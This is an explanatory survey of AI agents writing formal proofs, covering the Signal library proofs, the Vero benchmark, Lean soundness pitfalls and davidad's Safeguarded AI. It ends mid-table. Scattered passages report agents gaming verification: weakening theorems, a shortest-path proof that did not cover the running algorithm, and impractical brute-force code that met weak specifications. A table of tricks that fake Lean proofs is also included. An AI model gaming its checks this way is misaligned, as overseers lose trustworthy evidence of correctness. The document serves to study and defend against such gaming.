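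The glibc version reads many bytes at once and may read past the end of a text. If it reads 32 bytes and the text ends after five, the other 27 belong to something else. This is harmless as long as the program is allowed to read them. Linux grants access to memory in pages of 4,096 bytes. A 32-byte read that starts at position k of a page stays on that page if k is at most 4,064. If k is larger, the read continues into the next page, and the program crashes if it isn't allowed to read that page. The routine therefore has to detect this case and handle it separately, for either text. The proof has to show that it does so at every position, and that bytes past the end of a text never affect the answer.

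This is only a small part of what happens before `main`. Zellic's proof continues through memory allocation, input and output to the end of the process. The theorem is that every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. It allows the program to crash or get stuck during start-up, as long as the program does not first do certain things, such as write unexpected output. Someone should therefore also run the program to confirm that it reaches `main`. The proofs of CakeML's first programs on the Silver processor also allowed start-up failures.

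The theorem assumes that the processor is the same model as in Zellic's test machine, because on a different one glibc might choose another `strcmp`, which would need its own proof. It also assumes that Linux never refuses a request for memory, that nothing outside the process interferes with it, and that the user has not changed glibc's settings. Zellic has moved from a rare processor to a common one, but its model still covers only single-threaded programs that contain their own copy of glibc instead of linking to it dynamically. The programs must also always load at the same address, whereas most Linux distributions now build programs that can load at a different address each time, to make attacks harder.

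## The Signal messaging code, its specification and its proof checker

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs about libsignal, the library that encrypts conversations in the messaging app Signal. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which prove that the compiled code keeps messages secret and authentic under stated assumptions. These properties are much stronger than the no-crash theorem that Anthropic and Theorem used for 123 libraries. An app that sent every message unencrypted could still satisfy that theorem.

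Earlier projects had dealt with Signal's design and its code separately. *A Formal Security Analysis of the Signal Messaging Protocol* (2017) examined the protocol, the rules for what two phones send each other and when they change keys. In *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, the verification company Cryspen describes how it later helped Signal's developers verify some of their source code. Messages are secure only if the protocol is secure and the program follows it. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

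### How the agents wrote the proofs

DeepMind's system, AlphaProof Code, has four parts:

- An agent drafts the specification in Lean under human guidance. According to Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, both Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 helped with this step. People reviewed every specification.
- A formal model defines what each AArch64 instruction does. AArch64 is the 64-bit Arm instruction set, which nearly all smartphones use.
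- A team of Gemini agents searches for proofs on its own.
- A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel, the program that checks every step, confirms that it proves the approved specification.

The gatekeeper prevents an agent from weakening a theorem to make it easier to prove, which the CertiRocq developer had seen AI models do.

Five people directed the agents for four weeks, so the project took at most 20 person-weeks, compared with about 20 person-years for the original seL4 proof. The proofs cover 560 kilobytes of machine code, or about 140,000 instructions, with 46 lines of proof per instruction. The estimate for cJSON was 35 lines per instruction, for a much weaker property. Lines of Lean and Rocq are not strictly comparable, but the small difference suggests that in both projects most of the proof is about tracking registers and memory addresses, whatever the final theorem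 is.

DeepMind has not disclosed how much the computing cost, but Google says the method is computationally demanding (VPNLab, 2026, *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*). Swarat Chaudhuri, who worked on the project, said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software.

### Forward secrecy as a theorem

Forward secrecy means that someone who steals your keys today cannot read the messages you sent yesterday. Signal achieves this by changing keys with every message, a technique called ratcheting. In a simplified version, a function F takes the current 256-bit key k and returns two new ones:

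F(k) = (k′, m).

The app encrypts one message with m, deletes k and m, and keeps k′ for the next round. A thief who copies k′ can run F forwards to get later keys. To read earlier messages, the thief would have to run F backwards, which should be infeasible.

Cryptographers usually state this as a theorem about a game. The attacker controls the network and chooses two texts of equal length. The app picks one at random and encrypts it. Once both phones have deleted the key for that message, the attacker receives everything stored on them and guesses which text was encrypted. The program has forward secrecy if no efficient attacker, even one using a method nobody has thought of, can guess correctly with a probability noticeably above ½.

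How much the theorem is worth depends on the details of the game. If the attacker could copy the recipient's phone before the message arrived, no program could win, because the phone still needs the key to read the message. But if the attacker had to wait until the conversation ended, an app that kept all its old keys until then would pass, even though the point of forward secrecy is to avoid keeping old keys. The specification also has to define what is "stored" on a phone. If the definition includes only the official session record, the theorem does not cover a copy of an old key left elsewhere in memory.

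Forward secrecy does not protect later messages, because a thief with k′ could follow the ratchet indefinitely. Signal therefore also mixes in new random secrets that the phones exchange during the conversation. A thief who has lost access to the phone cannot compute these secrets and can no longer read new messages. Cryptographers call this post-compromise security.

DeepMind proved ten theorems about PQXDH, the handshake that gives two phones their first shared key, and the Triple Ratchet, which changes the keys afterwards. Both combine conventional cryptography with methods designed to resist quantum computers.

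### Symbolic and computational proofs

Some of the ten theorems are symbolic and others are computational. As positive-intentions' *ProVerif Verification* explains, a symbolic model treats encryption as an abstract operation. The attacker can intercept, change and send messages but cannot break the encryption. A symbolic proof shows that no sequence of permitted moves reveals the secret.

This can miss attacks. Suppose an app encrypts messages a and b by combining each with the same key k, bit by bit, using the operation XOR (⊕). An attacker who combines the two results gets

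(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The key has cancelled out, and what remains can reveal a lot about both messages. If the symbolic model's only rule is that the key opens the encrypted message, the attacker in the model can't cancel the key, so one could prove the app secure despite this attack.

In a computational proof, the attacker can be any efficient program and may do anything with the bits. The proof shows that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of its cryptographic building blocks. For the simple ratchet, assume that replacing F's 512 bits of output with random bits changes any efficient attacker's chance of success by at most ε. We make this replacement in the first round. The next key is now random, so the same assumption lets us make the replacement in the second round, and so on. After n replacements, the key for message n is random and unrelated to anything the thief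 holds. The attacker's chance of success against the real ratchet is therefore at most ½ + n·ε, plus whatever it could gain by breaking the encryption of a single message. If ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, then n·ε is below 2⁻⁹⁰ after 1,000 messages.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, but only against attackers with ordinary computers. A symbolic proof shows that the handshake stays secret from a future quantum attacker. The evidence about quantum attackers is therefore narrower and weaker, and Antipov notes that the project did not fully establish post-quantum security.

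### Two old bugs as a test of the specification

The researchers reintroduced two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago into test versions of the program. One caused the program to save an insecure session state, and the other broke a check on a public key when two users reconnected. In both cases the agents proved that the program violated a symbolic security theorem. Such a proof is much more informative than a failure to prove the program secure, which might only mean that the agents were not good enough.

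The test is also evidence that the theorems' assumptions can be met. If nothing could meet a theorem's assumptions, the theorem would hold for the faulty versions too, and the agents could not have proved a violation. Fonseca and colleagues had used a similar test to confirm the gap in IronFleet's specification.

The test covered only two known bugs, and it provides less evidence about the computational theorems than about the symbolic ones. The project found no new flaws in the parts of Signal it examined, but it found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, an older version of Signal's ratchet.

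### What the verified program leaves out

The theorems are about libsignal-cli, a small command-line program for 64-bit Arm Linux that the researchers built around version 0.105.4 of libsignal. It sets up a session between two users and exchanges messages. The researchers compiled it with the standard Rust compiler but, as with the RISC-V proofs, did not have to trust the compiler.

None of the theorems is directly about Signal's Android and iPhone apps, which contain much more code. The researchers expect the results to carry over only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. The proofs also leave out group chats, accounts used on several devices, and side channels such as timing and power use. WhatsApp uses Signal's protocol but has its own software. Antipov cites an independent 2026 study that found differences between libsignal and WhatsApp's web version.

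Another omission is key generation. If a phone's random numbers were predictable, an attacker could compute the keys without breaking any encryption, and all ten theorems would still be true. Attackers can also bypass the cryptography, for example by tricking users into linking an attacker's device to their accounts.

A company's reputation for verification does not show which of its code has proofs, or what those proofs establish. The *Cryspen Series* (2026), by Symbolic Software, a consultancy in a dispute with Cryspen, reports serious flaws in hpke-rs, a Cryspen library that one of Signal's own packages uses. One flaw broke forward secrecy, and another caused nonces, which are numbers that must never repeat under the same key, to be reused. By the consultancy's account, Cryspen replied with an essay on the strengths and limits of formal verification that did not mention hpke-rs.

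### The lines that people have to read

People still have to read the roughly 26,000 trusted lines that define the security goals and the processor. That is 0.4% of the proof, but nearly three times the length of the original seL4 kernel and more than five times the length of its abstract specification. Other projects can reuse the processor model, and anyone can test it against real chips, but a definition of secrecy can't be tested that way.

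In *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, Schneier (2026) quotes DeepMind as saying that agents audited the finished proof and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to examine. If this means 1% of the proof, it is 65,000 lines. If the five researchers split these lines equally and read 200 an hour, each would have needed about 65 hours, or 40% of a four-week job.

Letting AI choose what people read is risky, because nobody may notice a misleading definition that the agents overlook. An ordinary program can avoid this risk for definitions by tracing everything that a theorem's statement depends on. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The file that states the theorem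 draws on more than 250,000 lines of Lean, but only about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means.

### When a checked theorem says too little

The simplest way for a proof to pass and mean little is a wrong definition. A prime is a whole number of at least 2 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Suppose someone writes this in Lean and forgets the first condition:

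`def MyPrime (n : Nat) : Prop := ∀ d, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n`

Under this definition, n is prime if every divisor of n is 1 or n. The only divisor of 1 is 1, so Lean accepts a proof that 1 is prime. The proof is correct, but its definition of "prime" is not the usual one.

Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, tested this trick and five others, each of which appears to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Lean's normal build accepted all six files. Sonny then read Lean's report of the axioms each proof uses and ran two more checkers. The first, leanchecker, replays stored proofs through Lean's kernel. The second, nanoda, is a separate kernel written in Rust, which Sonny set to allow only Lean's three standard axioms.

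| Trick | Axiom report | leanchecker | nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "2 + 2 = 5" as an axiom | lists the axiom | accepts | refuses |
| Write "sorry" instead of a proof | lists the placeholder | accepts | refuses |
| Use a number system that contains only 0 | nothing unusual | accepts | accepts |
| Redefine the plus sign to add an extra 1 | nothing unusual | accepts | accepts |
| Leave "at least 2" out of the definition of a prime | nothing unusual | accepts | accepts |
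| Switch off the kernel's check | nothing unusual | rejects | rejects |

Software can expose a hidden axiom or a skipped check, but only a reader can notice that a definition is wrong.

Cryptographic proofs have a further problem, because they need assumptions about their building blocks and someone has to judge whether these are reasonable. For the simple ratchet, one might assume that F turns a random key into 512 exactly random bits. This resembles the assumption in the computational proof above, but no function can satisfy it, because F takes a 256-bit key and so has at most 2²⁵⁶ different outputs, while there are 2⁵¹² strings of 512 bits. Anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, including forward secrecy for an app that never deletes its keys. The correct assumption is only that no efficient attacker can distinguish F's output from random bits. Reviewers can guard against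 impossible assumptions by asking for a proof that at least one case satisfies them. The CakeML team discovered its inconsistent assumption when it tried to write such a proof for a real processor.

Some mistakes in a formal statement come to light because they make it impossible to prove. Buzzard shows a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and nobody could prove the statement. For Axiom's theorem, Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases on the list. He considers the existence of a proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because the theorem is that the list is complete, and a wrong definition would probably leave a real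 group off it, making the theorem false.

A security theorem offers much less reassurance of this kind. If the specification gives the attacker too much power, the theorem becomes false and the proof fails, but giving the attacker too little power makes the theorem easier to prove.

### Bugs in Lean's kernel

Even with a perfect specification, we still rely on the checker to verify the proof correctly. Lean's logic is probably trustworthy. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 result that ordinary set theory can be translated into Lean's kind of logic, and a version of that logic can be translated back into set theory with some extra axioms. But the kernel, the program that checks proofs, may apply the rules incorrectly.

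A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. In August 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published a postmortem on a soundness bug in its kernel. Such a bug can be serious even if it affects only a rarely used part of the logic, because a contradiction implies every statement. Anyone who could get the kernel to accept a proof that 0 = 1 could, with one more step, get it to accept a proof that libsignal is secure or a proof that it is not.

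People writing proofs by hand are unlikely to exploit such a bug by accident. AI agents are more of a concern because they sometimes game the test used to judge their work, and for a prover agent that test is whether the kernel accepts its proof. Buzzard thinks that Lean code provides important evidence, but that people have to run some tests on AI-written code before they rely on it. He disagrees both with people who trust anything Lean has checked and with those who think that a soundness bug and a tendency to cheat make the check nearly worthless.

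Independent checkers such as nanoda are a good defence against kernel bugs. Different people wrote them in different languages, so a false proof would have to get past two programs that are unlikely to have the same bug, although both could still be based on the same misunderstanding of the rules. When someone finds a soundness bug, they can fix the kernel and recheck old proofs. Most should still pass, and those that relied on the bug will fail.

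Rechecking a proof can require a powerful computer. Buzzard first asks whether a Lean project's formal statement matches the informal one, then whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran it in a sandbox, since code from an AI could in theory delete his files. His computer ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the proof compiled. DeepMind has published its Signal proofs, so outsiders can recheck them, though they may also need a large machine even though these proofs are half as long.

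### More theorems than people can review

Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, says it took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. Reading definitions has not sped up nearly as much, so review takes up a growing share of the human work.

The backlog is already visible in mathematics. OpenAI released 722 papers at once in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems among them that come with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who knew only that the paper comes with Lean code could easily be misled. Buzzard expects the remaining tests to succeed,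 but says people have not yet done them all.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had a coding agent write 77,700 lines of security software in SPARK, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier proved 49,280 claims about the code, and supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand. The proofs still missed several critical defects.

When people wrote proofs themselves, they also reviewed the specification, which is how the seL4 team found hundreds of problems in the kernel's design and specification. A person who has spent months on a theorem will probably be suspicious if it suddenly becomes easy, but an agent may just submit the proof. The 15 errors in the Double Ratchet analysis show that AI-assisted work can still uncover such problems. But people now have to look for them deliberately, by restoring old bugs, asking for examples that satisfy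 the assumptions, or having two groups write the same specification independently.

Signal was a favourable case for this kind of review because cryptographers had worked out precise definitions of secrecy long before DeepMind started. Most software has no such definitions, and people do not even agree on what some of it should do.

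## A test of AI agents on 43 whole software repositories

Anthropic and DeepMind chose which software to verify and then published their successes, so their results do not show how often AI agents fail. A benchmark can show this because its tasks are fixed in advance and every failure is counted. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) assembled 43 software repositories with 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 repositories in the main test, and there were ten that no agent completed.

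Thirteen of the repositories came from projects that already had proofs in Dafny, Verus or Rocq, and the other 30 from Python libraries. The researchers used AI to translate selected parts of each into Lean and reviewed the translations by hand. No Lean proofs of these specifications were public, so the agents could not have memorised them. Each repository has several modules but is small by commercial standards. The original code averaged 2,900 lines, and the best agent typically wrote about 65 lines of code and 1,100 lines of proof.

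### Writing the code and the proof together

Ye and colleagues illustrate the format with a bank ledger. The agent has to supply three functions, which create an account, check whether an account exists, and look up an account's balance. One specification is that a new account starts at zero:

For every account a and ledger L, if a does not exist in L, then getBalance(a, createAccount(a, L)) = 0.

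Suppose the ledger is a list and getBalance searches it from the front. A version of createAccount that puts new entries at the front is easier to verify than one that puts them at the end, though both are correct. If the new entry is at the front, the search finds it at once, and the proof takes a line or two. If it is at the end, the agent must first prove by induction that the search passes over every other entry.

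Because the choice of code matters so much, the researchers ran each agent in two modes. In the main mode, the agent writes both the code and the proofs, and in the other, it receives finished code and writes only the proofs. The agent has 90 minutes per repository and can run Lean any number of times. A repository counts as complete only if the agent proves every specification, because the code might violate any specification left unproved.

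### Safeguards against trivial proofs

To prevent an agent from getting a perfect score by weakening the specifications, the grader puts only the agent's functions and proofs into a fresh copy of the repository. It also rejects any proof that relies on axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. This rule eliminated 368 results, mostly because an agent had used Lean's compiler, rather than its kernel, to check a finite list of cases.

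Some tricks need no extra axiom. While the researchers were developing the benchmark, one agent had to write a function that finds the length of the shortest path through a network. For the proof, it defined the function as the minimum length of any path, which made optimality trivial to prove. It then attached an ordinary algorithm for the computer to run. The program gave the right answer on all 20,440 test networks, but the proof did not cover the algorithm. The grader now rejects this construction.

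### Proving that a specification is impossible

An agent can also fail because the benchmark contains a mistake. Ye and colleagues therefore let agents submit a proof that the supplied code violates its specifications, that no code could satisfy a particular specification, or that several specifications contradict one another.

One such contradiction concerned Base64, a way of writing binary data as text that uses "=" as padding. One specification required the program to recognise "=" as padding, while another required it to reject a range of characters that included "=". People had reviewed both specifications without noticing the conflict, but GPT-5.5 proved that no program could satisfy both. Agents helped find 38 faulty specifications in nine repositories, and the researchers repaired them all before the final tests.

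This method cannot find specifications that demand too little, the same weakness as in the Signal proofs.

### Results by model

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5.

| Model | Repositories completed, code and proofs | Repositories completed, proofs only | Specifications proved, code and proofs | Specifications proved, proofs only |
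|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 | 25 | 87% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 | 65% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 | 60% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | 47% | 46% |

The best configuration cost about $106 for each repository it completed. The others completed only repositories that it also completed in at least one of the two modes, so combining the agents would not have helped.

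The average repository has 63 specifications. If the best agent had an independent 87% chance of proving each one, it would complete a repository of that size about once in 5,000 attempts. It actually completed more than half of the repositories, so its failures must be concentrated in certain repositories. There are 219 specifications that no agent proved, and all of them are in the ten repositories that no agent completed.

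Newer models would probably score higher. Nobody seems to have published Vero results for them yet, but the Signal proofs of November 2026 involved newer models and were far longer than anything in Vero.

### Properties that depend on many steps

One of the programs tested was a digital piggy bank, a small program that holds money on a blockchain. All four configurations, in both modes, proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications, each about a single operation, for example that only the owner can smash the bank. They all failed on the other six, which concern everything that can happen over a series of operations.

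One of the six states that when no payments are pending, the balance in the program's own records equals the money in its blockchain account. The obvious approach is to show that every operation preserves this equality, but that is false. Suppose the bank holds 50 coins and the owner smashes it. The program sets its recorded balance to 0 and orders a payment of 50, but the coins stay in the account until the blockchain carries out the order. An invariant that survives this step is:

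money in the account = recorded balance + pending payments.

This equation becomes 50 = 0 + 50 after the order and 0 = 0 + 0 after the payment. When nothing is pending, it gives the required equality. The agent has to invent this more general statement because the specification does not contain it.

Agents that completed a repository usually built a library of such intermediate results, or lemmas. In 80 of the 82 successful runs, at least one lemma served two or more specifications, and lemmas typically made up more than 70% of the proof. Ye and colleagues counted how many layers of lemmas the best agent needed for each specification. When the agents wrote both code and proofs, the other runs proved 84% of the specifications that needed no lemmas and 51% of those that needed four or more layers. When the agents were given the code, the figures were 80% and 39%.

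The measurements suggest that the difficulty comes from the depth of the reasoning, though the researchers partly blame properties that span several modules. Specifications that relied on a supplied helper definition failed 15 percentage points more often than others, and those that called the same function repeatedly failed 12 points more often. Those that merely mentioned another module failed only slightly more often. In a large program, however, properties that need deep reasoning will usually span modules too, because no single module contains all the relevant definitions.

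### When agents choose the code

Agents sometimes proved more specifications when they could write their own code, because they could choose a simpler algorithm that was too slow for practical use. One repository assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Its supplied code uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but hard to verify, and every agent that had to verify it proved 12 of the 19 specifications. When they could write their own code, three of the four configurations proved all 19 with programs that tried every possible assignment. With 20 workers, there are about 2.4 billion billion assignments, too many to try. The specifications allowed such programs because they required the right answer but didn't limit the running time.

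In other cases, writing the code made the task harder. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 116 of 127 specifications for a data-compression repository when it was given the code, but none when it had to write the code itself. It had left three functions empty, so the repository did not compile and none of its proofs counted. Ye and colleagues also saw agents rewrite functions in ways that broke existing proofs or caused errors in other modules.

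The agents seldom went back to improve code that was hard to verify. In an algebra library, Claude Opus 4.8 left 76 scratch files, 16 of which contained attempts to prove that its version of a function matched the reference version. It could have made the proof trivial by copying the reference definition. Human verifiers routinely change a program to make its proof easier, and an agent that never does this will waste more effort as more proofs depend on each function.

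### Why larger programs are harder

As in seL4, every operation in a program must preserve every invariant. A program with 100 operations and 50 invariants has 5,000 pairs to check, and doubling both numbers raises that to 20,000. Most pairs are trivial because the operation does not touch the relevant data, but someone still has to find the ones that aren't. This is consistent with Heiser's view that verification effort grows with the square of a specification's size.

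Finding the right lemmas also becomes harder. Microsoft's *About the Leaderboard* compares textbook algorithms with tasks from eight verified systems, including operating-system kernels. The average proof is about five times as long in the real systems, but the code around it is about 30 times as long. *VeriSoftBench* (2026), which uses Lean repositories, found that AI was less likely to prove theorems that depended on long chains of other results. Models did better when shown only the relevant definitions and lemmas, but still failed on many theorems.

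### An agent that proved every lemma

A study from July 2026 seems to contradict these results. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, removed the proofs from existing Rocq projects and asked Claude Opus 4.7, an older model than the Opus in Vero, to write new ones. It proved every lemma they chose:

| Project | Lemmas proved | Proved at the first attempt |
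|---|---|---|
| Core of Iris, a logic for concurrent programs | 4,257 | 79% |
| RustBelt, safety proofs for Rust's standard libraries | 217 | 73% |
| reglang, a theory of text patterns | 318 | 75.5% |
| Unfinished Lean version of Iris | 72 | 90% |

When Rocq rejected a proof, the agent received the failing line, the error message and the statement it still had to prove, and could retry up to 30 times. The hardest lemma took nearly six hours. The agent had no internet access, but the original Rocq proofs are public and may have been in its training data. Kan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely because, apart from trivial cases, the new proofs differ from the originals. The last 72 lemmas had no Lean proofs to memorise, although similar Rocq proofs exist.

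The main difference from Vero is that experts had already designed the definitions and split the theory into lemmas. Suppose a theorem depends on lemma C, which depends on B, which depends on A. Kan and colleagues' agent proved each one separately, with the earlier lemmas available. A Vero agent sees only the final theorem and has to invent A, B and C. How the theory is split seems to matter even when the lemmas are given. The Lean version of Iris splits material that takes 49 lemmas in Rocq into 72 smaller ones, and the agent proved 90% of them at the first attempt, compared with 76% of the Rocq lemmas.

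Time also explains some of the difference. Vero allows an average of 86 seconds per specification, while the agent spent an average of 321 seconds on each Iris lemma. The two Claude models in Vero were still writing proofs when time ran out. But GPT-5.5 at its highest setting had completed 25 of its 27 repositories after 45 minutes, so a somewhat longer deadline would probably not have helped it much.

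### Proofs about kernels

Research on kernels also suggests that existing lemmas are important. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) describes the seL4 proofs as a network of more than 100,000 lemmas and theorems, linked by long chains across many files. Early language models proved few of them. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a theorem that a person had proved in three steps but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to prove. Both models misused a proof command that the seL4 project relies on and cited lemmas that do not exist.

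He and colleagues instead trained small models on individual steps from the existing proofs. Their system proposes a step, runs it in Isabelle, discards any result that has a counterexample, and continues from the most promising of the rest. It proved up to 77.6% of the test theorems, but people had written all the theorems and most of the lemmas it needed.

The AI-written proof of the xv6 kernel is the best evidence that agents can also build the lemmas. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* describes many Claude agents working in parallel on one shared repository, where they could change specifications as well as proofs. A separate process continuously rechecked everything and listed the axioms behind the main theorem. The agents had months instead of 90 minutes, and each could build on the others' lemmas. The missing libraries in Vero are therefore not a fundamental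 limit, at least for a small kernel. But rechecking took longer as the xv6 proof grew, which slowed every later change.

### Keeping proofs valid as software changes

As with Dafny, a new version of the verifier can break a finished proof even if nobody changes the program. *KVERUS* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the memory-management module of Asterinas, an operating-system kernel written in Rust, had to adapt their proofs to new versions of the Verus verifier eight times in six months. One update began to require an explicit reason why certain loops must end. An earlier AI tool solved 234 benchmark tasks with the oldest version of Verus tested, but only 178 with the newest. The paper's own tool, KVerus, which looks up the current Verus documentation, solved 254 with the oldest and 251 with the newest, although it solved only 217 with a version in between.

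KVerus also searches the repository for relevant definitions and lemmas. With Claude Sonnet 4, it solved 51% of tasks from three repositories in at least one of three runs, while the same model with repeated prompting alone solved 4.5%. On the Asterinas module, KVerus solved 52 of 166 tasks, but only seven without its information about lemmas. Sonnet 4 is an old model, so the success rates are out of date, but newer models still need a way to find the relevant lemmas.

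The tool proved 23 previously unverified functions and lemmas in the module, and the kernel's developers accepted the proofs. It kept failing on one operation that skips an empty part of memory while locking a region. The specification wrongly allowed the operation to move past the end of the region, and an expert had to add the missing conditions. Liu and colleagues conclude that people should still review the specifications and the generated proofs. In one case, an expert replaced more than 100 lines of generated proof with 34.

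A change can also be verified without verifying the whole program. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) did this for 500 real bug reports about Python software. In one, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The specification requires every point to lie inside the plot's bounding box and every side of the box to touch a point. Without the second condition, a box that was too large would also pass.

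The corrected code calls an existing function that returns the points. The researchers assumed as an axiom that this function returns every point in order when simplification is switched off. They tested the axiom on many inputs but did not verify the function. Using an axiom keeps the proof small however large the library is, but if someone later changes the function, the axiom may become false while the old proof still passes. The verified code is a translation of the Python fix, and only tests and AI reviewers check that the two match.

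Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85% of the bugs according to the benchmark's hidden tests. Only 58% of the bugs had a fix that also survived a search for inputs on which it behaved differently from the official fix. When Ma and colleagues gave the model a correct formal specification, the share that passed the hidden tests rose to 95%. Part of this gain came from showing the model which functions to change, but that information alone raised the share only to 88%. The model did no better when it wrote its own specification. In a separate test, 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and most of the others failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour.

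None of these bug fixes had earlier proofs to preserve. In a large verified program, an agent would also have to repair every proof that its change broke, which for seL4 could take far more work than the change itself. Ye and colleagues name such maintenance as a subject for future benchmarks.

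## Davidad's proposal for a formal model of the world

The specifications in Vero, and those for the Python bug fixes, describe what a program returns. When an AI runs a warehouse or a power grid, people also care about its effects on the world, and a proof about the program alone cannot show that nobody will get hurt. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, proposed a way to extend formal verification to these effects. People and AI would write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and agree on what must not happen in it. They would then train an AI to act in that model, and release the AI only with a proof that the chance of harm, according to the model, stays below a chosen bound.

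Dalrymple published the plan in December 2022 as the Open Agency Architecture. He later led a £59 million programme based on it, Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

### From a model of everything to a gatekeeper

The original plan was extremely ambitious. davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, wanted an AI powerful enough to end the "acute risk period", the time in which badly controlled AI could cause a global catastrophe, without causing one itself. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, explain the steps:

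1. Language models turn scientific knowledge, from about two million papers, into a formal world model, and people check it line by line. Other language models help people state what they want, and look for situations that meet the stated wishes but that people would hate.
2. An AI learns to act inside the model, much as a program learns chess by playing. Model checking then has to prove that its strategy respects the stated wishes. If several strategies pass, a bargaining procedure chooses between them on behalf of everyone with a stake in the result.
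3. People examine the chosen strategy with other methods, such as deliberate attempts to make it fail.
4. The AI carries out the strategy and gives small tasks to narrower AIs. Each AI has to stop after a set time, for example a week for the main one and a minute for the others.

Kolly and Segerie compare the world model to a mixture of Google Earth and video games. It would cover many scales but use the finest ones only where they matter. If a robot is doing a chemistry experiment, the model needs enough chemistry to rule out an explosion, but it can ignore the molecules in an empty room.

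ARIA's version began with narrower tasks, such as balancing an electricity grid. Developers usually test an AI on a finite set of questions and release it if few of the answers are unsafe. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a stronger condition:

For every plausible starting condition, the probability that the AI's actions lead to an unsafe course of events is at most p.

A "gatekeeper" would enforce this. Some AI models would help experts write the world model, and people would review every change. Another AI, possibly far more capable than any human, would search for the proof, and a verified checker would accept or reject it.

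### A warehouse robot

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide such a system into three parts. The world model describes how the surroundings respond to the AI's actions, the safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and the verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the model. A simple warehouse robot shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the world model consists of these assumptions:

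- The robot moves at up to 2 metres per second and measures the distance to the nearest person every 0.1 seconds.
- When it brakes, it loses at least 4 metres per second of speed every second.
- A person may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second.

The specification is that the robot never touches a person while it is moving. Suppose the robot brakes to a stop whenever it measures a distance below 1.9 metres, and starts again only when the distance is at least 1.9 metres. In the worst case, it measures exactly 1.9 metres and keeps going for 0.1 seconds while the person walks towards it. They approach each other at 4 metres per second, so the gap shrinks by 0.4 metres. The robot then takes half a second to stop and travels 0.5 metres, while the person walks 1 metre. These distances add up to 1.9 metres, so the robot has stopped by the time they can touch. The same argument applies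 to every measurement, so the robot meets the specification however long it runs.

Nobody had to predict where the person would go. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for modelling people. The model contains a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, and the proof has to cover all of them. The disadvantage is that the robot must allow for behaviour that hardly ever happens, and it never moves if somebody is always within 1.9 metres.

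The proof also doesn't depend on how the robot chooses its route. An unverified neural network could steer, provided that a small verified program can override it and brake. Dalrymple's thesis describes a general version of this design, in which a verifier checks before each action that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The rebuilt helicopter was similar in that its safety did not depend on the camera software. However, a safe backup can be hard to design. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that one cannot simply switch off the controller of a moving car.

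The assumptions could also be false. Someone might run at 5 metres per second, or spilled oil might double the braking distance. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the system to compare what it observes with the model and switch to the backup if the two don't match. This helps if the mismatch shows up early enough, but the robot may not detect the oil until it brakes.

### How strong each part can be

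Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. These examples come from their scales:

| Part | Weak version | Stronger version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
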